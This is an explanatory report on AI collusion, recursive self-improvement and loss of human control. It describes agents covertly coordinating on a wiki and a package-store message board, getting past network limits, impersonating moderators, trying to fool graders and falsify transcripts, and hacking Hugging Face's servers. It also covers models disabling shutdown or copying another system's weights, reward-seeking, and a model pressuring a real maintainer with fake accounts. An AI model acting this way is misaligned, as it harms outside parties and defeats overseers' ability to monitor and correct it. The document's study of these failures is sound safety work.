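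Bargaining theory suggests the same outcome. What a party can demand depends on what it could get by refusing. If people would certainly lose a conflict and could do no damage while losing, their alternative to a deal is worth nothing, and purely self-interested systems have no reason to offer them anything. People are in a much better position today because they control the chips, the power stations and the off switches. They could demand the most before handing over that control.

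Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't join the coordination schemes of superintelligent systems, partly because they can't reason reliably about such systems' code. People also couldn't prove that they would keep their own promises.

An AI that people can correct may also be unable to represent them in a merger. In the 2019 post, Dai points out that an AI that lets people shut down or change it and its successors seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. A merged successor either accepts human correction or it doesn't. If it does, people could later redirect it entirely to their own aims, and the other partner would lose everything it had bargained for. The safest kind of AI might therefore miss out on the benefits of merging and fall behind.

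One speaker in the discussion transcript *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025) expects that even if people survived, they would become as irrelevant as suited the larger agents, and that the result would horrify people today.

If at least one of the negotiating systems really served human interests, people might do better. *What is a "value handshake"?* raises this possibility, and Hibbard (2015) makes a similar suggestion in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Hibbard thinks AIs serving different groups might see that competing could end very badly for some people, and negotiate a shared utility function to protect the people they serve.

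An aligned AI system could help people even if it were weak. If it had only a 5% chance of winning a conflict that would destroy a fifth of the resources, any deal that gave it between 4% and 24% of the resources would leave both sides better off than fighting. Four percent of a vastly larger economy might be worth more than everything people own today.

The outcome for people would depend largely on how the deal divided resources. If both systems agreed to a lottery, people might have a 5% chance of getting everything and a 95% chance of getting nothing, which would be a terrible deal for them. Maximizing a weighted sum of the two systems' utilities could be better, because people would probably value the first few percent of the resources much more than the rest. Suppose the aligned system's utility is the square root of its share, while the other system's utility is linear in its share.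 A weight of 0.5 on human interests then gives people 25% of the resources, a weight of 0.3 gives them about 4.6%, and any weight above zero gives them something.

To secure even a small share, however, the aligned system would have to be powerful enough to be worth bargaining with and good enough at checking the successor to avoid being cheated. It would also have to withstand threats against the people it cared about, which a system indifferent to people could ignore. The developers would have to be right that it was aligned, because people could no longer correct it once it had handed over its resources and shut itself down.

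## Evidence that AI agents cooperate against instructions

Some AI agents have cooperated without being asked to, although no AI systems have merged. In two incidents in 2026, agents running inside OpenAI found ways to leave messages for one another and used the messages to cheat on their tasks. In one incident, hundreds of agents also broke into another company's servers.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of AI systems can go wrong. Systems with the same goal can fail to work together (miscoordination), systems with different goals can fail to cooperate (conflict), and systems can cooperate when they shouldn't (collusion). Collusion in this sense doesn't require secrecy or bad intentions. Two pricing programs that keep each other's prices high are colluding, even if neither contains a plan to cheat customers.

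### The German wiki

DSEWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers that people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. In May and June 2026, AI agents that called themselves OpenAI agents filled it with messages. The agents left about 18,000 posts on this and other sites, according to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which four researchers published on collusion.wiki on 4 September.

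The agents had to look up facts on the web under time limits. Each agent usually faced five questions in a row. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then a 43-minute break, but very little time for each later question, and it couldn't see those questions in advance. Answers from other agents were therefore valuable.

OpenAI let the agents read the web but not write to it. The agents found a way around this, and on 24 May they began posting lists of useful links. On 16 June they started addressing one another directly. Simon Willison, a programmer who analysed the data, estimates that there were about 13,000 edits over the next week. The agents asked for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. When one agent posted a method for getting past OpenAI's network limits, another reported using it 14 minutes later.

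A human moderator had been deleting the posts since early June. One agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, so it saved a backup under a name beginning with ZZZ. Other agents impersonated the moderators.

Visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses first appeared on 21 June, and the posts almost stopped the next day. OpenAI didn't disclose the incident until the researchers published their report. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026) reports that the company then acknowledged its agents had used the wiki to coordinate. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered this "an instance of misalignment" similar to others it had already shared. Later that month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary scheme for disclosing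 such behaviour, along with six reports. Volunteers have kept finding more sites where agents seem to have gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

Thomas Larsen, one of the four researchers, described the agents as "hyper-focused on succeeding at their tasks" in a post quoted in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But the researchers could read only what the agents posted, not the private reasoning that OpenAI holds, so they had to infer the agents' motive from their behavior.

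### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The evidence about motive is much better here, because investigators could read the agents' reasoning. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

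OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a secret string of characters as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents given these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

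On 8 July, one of the agents noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software packages and that it could leave text there. It posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent that found these messages wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

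The agents soon worked out how to generate the secret string for any task. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the string in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this grader, but OpenAI wasn't running that check.

The agents divided up the work. One with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then sent out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Some groups tried to replace their practice programs with easier ones, while others tried to falsify their transcripts or learn how the grading worked. The agents developed rules for claiming shared work and vetoing risky plans. After one agent accidentally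 impersonated another, they began to sign some messages cryptographically.

Some experiments were likely to ruin the running agent's own task. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and pressured agents that had already seen the secret string and so expected to fail. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

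The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for information about the grader. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents gained control of some of the company's servers. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in.

A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

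METR had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
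| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the agents, the main reason seemed to be understanding the grader. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. More often, agents noticed the problem and went ahead. "However task impossible, peers doing it," one wrote. "We should continue." METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

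The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. METR didn't catch the model lying, but found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so it may have made them look more honest or better organised than they were.

### Experiments on collusion and loyalty

In one set of controlled experiments, researchers offered twelve models secret tools for working with an ally at the expense of other agents. Even when the offer described the arrangement as unfair, ten of the models accepted at least 98% of the time, and they often acknowledged the unfairness. The other two refused that offer but accepted the same tools when the wording was neutral. Models that used the tools gained lasting leads over the agents left out.

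In another set of experiments, researchers gave agents a joint task with a known best result and measured how far short of it the group fell. Most models showed some tendency to collude when given a secret channel. But agents often planned in their messages to collude and then acted normally, so the plans did little harm to the joint task. The 70,000 messages in the Hugging Face incident also don't necessarily mean that the agents coordinated effectively. The agents never found a general way past the grader during the days METR studied, and METR couldn't tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

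In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would, without being asked, protect another AI system from being shut down. The models learned only about their past interactions with the other system. Some introduced deliberate errors, disabled the shutdown process or copied the other system's weights. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown process in about 15% of trials when the other system had been uncooperative, and in nearly all trials when it had been cooperative.

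### Why did the agents cooperate?

The agents may have cooperated because it helped them complete their tasks. They may have been imitating the fiction, forum threads and office chats in their training data. Or they may have had a shared aim of their own, such as gaining resources for AI systems in general.

An agent that cares only about its own task should drop joint work that stops being useful, and several did. The main coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice programs, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no sign of a connection. Another agent had proposed an experiment to learn about the grader, but cancelled its own version minutes before submitting its work because the risk to its task was too high.

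The sacrifices are harder to explain this way. Some agents had little left to lose, but many also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit. METR saw only a few explicit trades, and no agents that took from the group while avoiding its work. One researcher suggested to METR that training might explain this behaviour, because developers had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent with that habit might treat a request on the message board as a legitimate instruction. METR had no mandate to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation remains a guess.

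Imitation would account for much of the tone, since talk of altruism, sacrifice and "the collective" resembles science fiction about AI. It also fits the shutdown experiments, where saving another system did nothing for the assigned task and the models were more loyal to a good colleague, as people often are. But the agents on the message board tested their ideas against real computers for days, abandoning methods that failed and improving ones that worked, and they couldn't have done that just by copying a story. A cleaner test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one of them without any text about AI systems helping each other, and compare how often they cooperate.

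If agents shared an aim, it should outlast the task, and they would have reason to hide it from people. METR found plenty of reasoning about getting past automated checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding human attention. In the cases METR saw, agents that wanted to falsify their transcripts always wanted to do so to fool the grader. The agents' interest in infrastructure and credentials is more ambiguous, because a group seeking power would want these things, but so would an agent that needed better internet access for its task.

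The agents were therefore most likely pursuing their tasks and helping one another out of learned habit. A shared aim could still develop later. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, warns that inventing their own ways of communicating could make it easier for agents to develop misaligned goals.

### The objection to the word "rogue"

A sceptic can object that calling these agents "rogue" makes software sound like people rebelling. OpenAI trained models to achieve high scores, gave some of them impossible tasks, let them run for days and failed to separate them properly. The models then looked for high scores wherever they could find them. On this view, the incidents were failures of security and test design, and discussing what the agents wanted only distracts from fixing those failures.

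noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a post on a company blog, accepts that coordination doesn't prove intention, but argues that this makes no practical difference. Anyone trying to contain agents has to stop the behaviour, whatever its cause. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers either way. The sceptical account is also close to Omohundro's argument for worrying about AI, in which the chess robot needs no malice to cause trouble.

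The sceptic is right that the cause matters for choosing a remedy. Better tests and stronger barriers would help a great deal if the cause were impossible tasks and poor isolation, but much less if the agents had a lasting aim of their own. Removing impossible tasks wouldn't be enough in any case, because the agents on the wiki were answering ordinary questions.

### How far is this from a lasting alliance?

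To take power from people, AI systems would have to stay allied for much longer than these agents did. The agents worked together for days or weeks, and depended on OpenAI's chips the whole time. After many of their runs ended on 12 July, activity on the main board fell sharply.

However, the alliance did not depend on any one agent. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a successor, and after 13 July a later set of agents found the board and adopted the signing scheme. Deleting messages stopped the communication only briefly. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July, after heavy traffic from agents crashed the software store. It restarted its experiments the next day, and within about 20 hours the new agents were exchanging messages.

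The agents also didn't have to deal with the hardest part of a merger by agreement, which is dividing something scarce. An agent that discovers a way to cheat loses nothing when all the others use it too, but two systems that want the same chips can't share them so easily. When the agents on the board had to share files that only one of them was supposed to change, some waited for permission and others ignored requests to hold off. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, then went ahead when none came.

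Copies of one model probably cooperate more readily than different models, but the evidence is indirect. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release. METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed too short to make sense to anyone else, perhaps because the same or a similar model had written them while doing a similar task. Copies may also be able to find one another without arranging a meeting place. Mowshowitz reports that researchers located some of the message boards partly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol where it would look for them if it went rogue.

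About 5% of the attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so different models can work together too. We can't tell whether Sol was less likely to join, because METR doesn't report how many copies of each model OpenAI launched. Both models also came from OpenAI. METR notes that other companies' agents have set up similar message boards, including in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, but cooperation among one developer's agents is weak evidence that agents from rival companies would work together. A direct test would give the same tasks to groups of copies and to mixed groups from several companies, then compare how many agents in each group cooperated against instructions.

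## How people could lose control during rapid self-improvement

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, people could still stop them and learn what they had done. OpenAI controlled the chips, Hugging Face could lock the agents out, and investigators could read the transcripts afterwards. The agents were also taking a hacking test rather than building OpenAI's next model.

To correct an AI system, people have to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, and change the system or switch it off before it does serious harm. Rapid self-improvement could interfere with each of these steps, often without any AI deliberately resisting.

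### Passing aims on to a successor

An AI system that helps build its successor may write training data, score the successor's answers, write the programs that check its work, or recommend which experiments to run. If the older system is misaligned, any of these could pass its aims on to the successor. The older system might do this on purpose, since Bostrom's argument implies that preserving its goals could matter more to an AI than its own survival. It could also happen by accident, much as student models in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments picked up their teacher's habit of cheating at chess by training on lists of numbers the teacher had generated.

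Each new generation of a self-improving AI is another chance for a dangerous aim to appear without anyone noticing. Suppose the chance is 2% per generation, and all later generations inherit the aim. The chance that this happens within a year is then about 4% with a new generation every six months, and about 22% (1 − 0.98^12) with one every month. The 2% is only an illustration, and generations might each carry less risk if they change less.

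A misaligned system would have trouble deliberately passing on its aims to a successor, for the same reason its developers failed to give it the aims they wanted. The successor might end up with different aims, but that wouldn't help people much, because those aims might not match what people want either.

### When research outruns review

Suppose a company takes two weeks to review each new model before letting it work on the next one. If development takes six months, the review lengthens each generation only from 26 weeks to 28. If AI cuts development to one month, the same two-week review lengthens each generation by almost half.

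| Time to develop a model | Models a year without review | Models a year if each waits for review | Progress lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3 months | 4 | 3.5 | 13% |
| 1 month | 12 | 8.2 | 32% |
| 1 week | 52 | 17 | 67% |

The company could let the model start work before the review is finished. If developing a successor takes six months, the model would have done about 8% of that work by the time the reviewers reported a problem. If it takes one month, the model would have done 46%. If it takes one week, two more generations would already exist, and both might have inherited the problem.

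Reviews can be shorter than two weeks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before using its agents more widely inside the company. Developers could accept a day's delay even if a new generation arrived every month, but some problems take much longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed some of the transcripts. In those seven months, AI systems could go through about one generation at the slower pace or seven at the faster one.

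Reviewers may also understand less of what they read. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "As the systems become more capable, the results become harder to interpret." Piper imagines a head of research who receives AI-written reports on the work of hundreds of thousands of agents, with each report arriving before she has finished the previous one.

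Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a "capability–control gap" between what AI can do and what people can understand and interrupt. They point out that this gap can widen for a while without harm if existing safeguards have some margin. They also admit that nobody has a common unit for measuring both, so it would be hard to know how much margin was left.

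### AI judging AI

The obvious remedy is to have AI do the reviewing, and companies already do this. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes each, one person would have needed about 380 years of full-time work to review them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on the dangers of its own models, includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of misalignment risk.

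These are sensible uses of AI, since people could never have read most of those transcripts. But it is hard to know when to trust the judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight that developers have handed to AI. Developers can test an AI judge on examples of bad behaviour, but only on the kinds they have thought of.

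People might keep the final say and still lose control, because their approval would no longer act as a check. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares them to a judge deciding whether to grant bail after software has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to simple software in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI's argument about an even more capable AI.

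### One flaw in many systems

Suppose a company uses ten AI systems for research, security and monitoring, and each has a 5% chance of a dangerous flaw. If the systems have separate origins and unrelated flaws, there is a 40% chance that at least one is flawed, but almost no chance that all ten are. The sound systems could then help detect and contain the others. If all ten descend from one model and share its flaws, the chance that any is flawed drops to 5%, but a flaw would affect all of them.

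A shared origin therefore makes small failures less common but total failure far more likely. It can also make repairs easier, because one correction could fix all ten systems. But people would have to find the flaw while they still controlled the systems, and without relying on any of them to report it.

### The cost of stopping

A company that sees warning signs can pause, but its rivals may carry on. Conitzer, who studies game theory and AI, models this as a game between two players. A player who starts recursive self-improvement gains a benefit of 1 but causes some expected damage to both players. The table shows the results for one player.

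| Expected damage | Both hold back | Only this player goes ahead | Only the rival goes ahead | Both go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 from each process | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 from each process | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 from each process | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 1.5 in total, from one process or two | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

If each process causes damage of 0.25, both players benefit when both go ahead. Damage of 0.75 creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. With damage of 1.5, going ahead hurts the player who does it, so neither has a reason to race.

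In the last row, a second process adds no further danger, perhaps because self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does. Each player should then go ahead if the other does and hold back otherwise. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Once one of them lights candles, the other is no safer for going without.

The difference affects what kind of agreement could work. In the prisoner's dilemma each player gains by cheating, so an agreement needs penalties. In the flammable house neither player wants to be the only one to start, so reliable proof that the other hasn't started might be enough. But this assumes both players agree about the danger. If one believes the damage is only 0.25, that player will go ahead whatever the other does, and the more worried player may then follow.

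### Do models learn the wrong aims?

During training, a program called a *grader* scores a model's work. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what models believed about the grader:

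1. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and papers about a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code.

Both kinds of quotation mark work equally well in the programming language the researchers used, so if each copy uses the kind it thinks the grader prefers, its belief about the grader is probably guiding its choice. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party.

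They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. In conflicts between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preferences changed little over the run.

Another test made models choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

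Reward-seeking may be hard to remove. Developers usually correct a wrong aim by training the model on cases where the right aim would lead to different behaviour. But a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score full marks on those cases too, so there will be no error for training to correct. If such a model helped to build a successor, it might work carefully where a grader would look and carelessly elsewhere.

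These unfinished models lacked the safety training that developers normally add, so the results don't show how released models behave. Seeking reward also differs from seeking power. A model that wants high scores may be manageable while people control the scoring, but Højmark and colleagues warn that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize the scoring process.

### A security test that reached real people

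In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

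In the worst run, the AI system submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. On 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and UK AISI stopped the tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

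Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters. To test whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

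Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was engaging in "motivated reasoning", probably because it was trying to complete its task. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an invented character because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly bad arguments the researchers found supported continuing. This kind of reasoning can also mislead an AI monitor. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's explanations would have made its actions look acceptable.

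The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, with Claude Opus 5 directing the tests.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
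| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. The company may have improved their alignment, or the newer models may have behaved well because they thought they were being tested. They raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

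OpenAI's figures rose with each model, but they are hard to interpret too. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it may have thought its attacks were harmless. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles that a more capable model might have overcome.

The same fault appeared in models from two companies, so using systems from different developers may give less protection than the example of ten unrelated systems suggests.

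### How much risk is there now?

Anthropic's August report concluded that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, examined that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training.

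The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Their review was relatively quick and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, but removed nothing from it.

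Rapid self-improvement would take away the protection that limited capability provides. The low risk in July 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the risk after a year of much faster progress.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report contrary evidence from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test built around fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. By contrast, training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

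Good conduct can carry over from one setting to a very different one, and how developers teach it matters. Mythos 5 failed to carry good conduct over in a similar way, from saying what is right to doing it. The replays involved long, difficult tasks, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to such tasks than to direct questions. Nobody can yet be confident that a model that behaves well in fictional dilemmas will keep doing so through months of work on a successor.

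### Could AI make its successors safe?

People might keep control if AI speeds up safety research as well as capabilities research. Claude agents have already made rapid progress on one alignment problem, which is how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. If people could align the first automated researcher, thousands of copies of it could work on aligning the second, which would be only slightly more capable. The second could do the same for the third, so people would never have to work out by themselves how to control something vastly smarter than they are.

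The first system would have to do this work honestly. Earlier models often refused to help with safety research, but UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never did. In tests of whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Seven percent is too high for work that every later system would depend on, though the result for Opus 4.7 suggests that developers can reduce it. UK AISI urges caution about all these figures, partly because models increasingly recognise tests.

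Conitzer welcomes AI's help with alignment research but considers fully automating it a contradiction in terms. Building the AI that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people did, so they would have to get it right. He doubts they can when they don't know what they are preparing for. At an event in October 2026, he joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. Their suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

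He thinks the suggestions varied so much because people were imagining three different outcomes. AI might become a much stronger version of today's systems, still working mostly through computers. It might act directly in the physical world, running factories and robots, but for reasons people could follow. Or it might think in ways people couldn't grasp, in which case they wouldn't understand its choices well enough to guide it.

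A supporter could answer that nobody needs to foresee the final outcome if each generation only has to align the next. This is the best reply to Conitzer, but it depends on errors not accumulating. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of failure at each step became a 22% chance of failure over twelve steps. The process would be much safer if later systems reliably found and repaired their predecessors' mistakes, but there is little evidence yet on whether they would.

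### A three-year warning and a sceptic

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

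Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, concedes that recursive self-improvement sounds concerning, but writes that fears of all-powerful AI escaping human control "aren't based in actual reality". That goes too far after the summer's incidents, in which agents broke out of tests and attacked outsiders. Sceptics have a better argument in Sienicki and Sienicki's point that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole path. No AI has yet escaped correction for long or passed a dangerous aim through several generations.

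The reward-seeking study supports Christiano's account of how training goes wrong but can't support his date. That date depends on how soon AI takes over the research and whether reward-seeking models would try to take power at all. Three years is possible if progress keeps accelerating, but much less likely if chips or ideas run short.

### Limits on self-improvement

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but not on what form it should take. The simplest proposal, from Ord, is that leading laboratories report their generation times. Regulators would first have to decide what counts as a generation, since a company could release one model a year while going through several generations internally. They would also need to know how large each improvement was and have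 access to training records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls for research on ways to measure how far AI has automated AI research and to alert outside authorities when internal systems cross legal thresholds.

A cap on speed could limit either progress or the resources that go into it. Progress is hard to measure precisely. METR's analyses of Anthropic's pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, so an inspector enforcing a limit of twice the old rate couldn't tell whether the company had broken it. Chips are easier to count, but each chip does more as software improves. If software efficiency doubled every six months, regulators would have to cut the permitted number of chips by three quarters within a year to keep the AI workforce the same size.

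Governments could also require pauses, either after every generation or when tests reveal a danger. A pause needs a trigger that everyone accepts in advance and a clear test for when it can end. It also has to cover research inside the company, because a model can help build its successor without going on sale. Rivals would also have to stop and prove that they had. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends work on hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing their secrets. If Conitzer's flammable house is the right model, such proof might be enough. In his prisoner's dilemma, a player always gains 0.25 by going ahead, so a pause would also need a penalty for cheating that is larger than 0.25.

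The strictest proposal is to require human approval of every successor. Reviewers would need enough time, the authority to refuse, and evidence that didn't come only from the model under review or closely related models. Developers could test the process by occasionally submitting models with planted flaws and counting how many the reviewers rejected. The rules would also have to cover cases where reviewers can't understand the evidence. Allowing the company to go ahead anyway would make approval fail when self-improvement is fastest, but forbidding it would force the company to stop while its rivals might continue.

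## From a technical lead to lasting control

An AI system that escaped correction would still face everyone who wanted to stop it. Governments have armies, cloud companies have chips, and other developers have AI systems of their own. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that one system might get far enough ahead to overcome them all. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises the chapter that makes this case. It depends on four premises:

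1. AI rises quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it.
2. The leading project gets through much of that rise before its nearest rival does.
3. The leader can turn its greater ability into power over everyone else.
4. The leader wants to use that power to form a singleton.

In the historical technology races that Bostrom considered, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. A lead of that size matters little if the rise in AI capability takes decades, but if it takes weeks, the leader may finish before anyone else starts.

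The fourth premise is open to doubt, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't try to conquer the world. Bostrom thinks the things that restrain people would restrain an AI less. A government offered a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction would almost certainly refuse, but an AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount might accept, because winning could give it far more than twice what it already had. This again assumes that training produces a system with open-ended aims. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, adds that ruling the world might be a poor way for an AI with many different aims to satisfy them.

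### How three months become thirty

Suppose two developers progress at the same speed, with one three months behind the other. The leader's AI then takes over its research and makes progress ten times as fast. In the three months before the rival reaches the same point, the leader makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace. If AI only triples the pace, the leader makes nine months' worth.

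Thirty months is a long time in AI. A system that far behind the leaders in December 2026 would be roughly as capable as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

In calendar time, though, the rival is still only three months behind. If it speeds up in the same way, it will be able to do in March whatever the leader can do in December. The leader may be able to win easily if it acts at once, but it can't spend a year preparing an attack and assume that its rival will make no progress.

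Theft would shrink the gap. If spies copied the leader's weights and had them running a month later, on as many chips as the leader uses, the thief would be one month behind. At the faster pace, that month equals ten months of ordinary progress. The thief might fall further behind later because it would lack the leader's training data and programs.

Shared suppliers can have a similar effect. Suppose part of the leader's speedup comes from better chips, and the manufacturer sells them to both companies at the same time. If the chips alone double the rival's pace, the rival needs only six weeks to make the three months of progress it is missing.

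| Situation | Rival's delay | Gap in ordinary progress at 10× speed | Gap at 3× speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader shares nothing | 3 months | 30 months | 9 months |
| Both buy chips that double the rival's pace | 1.5 months | 15 months | 4.5 months |
| The rival steals the weights and runs them a month later | 1 month | 10 months | 3 months |

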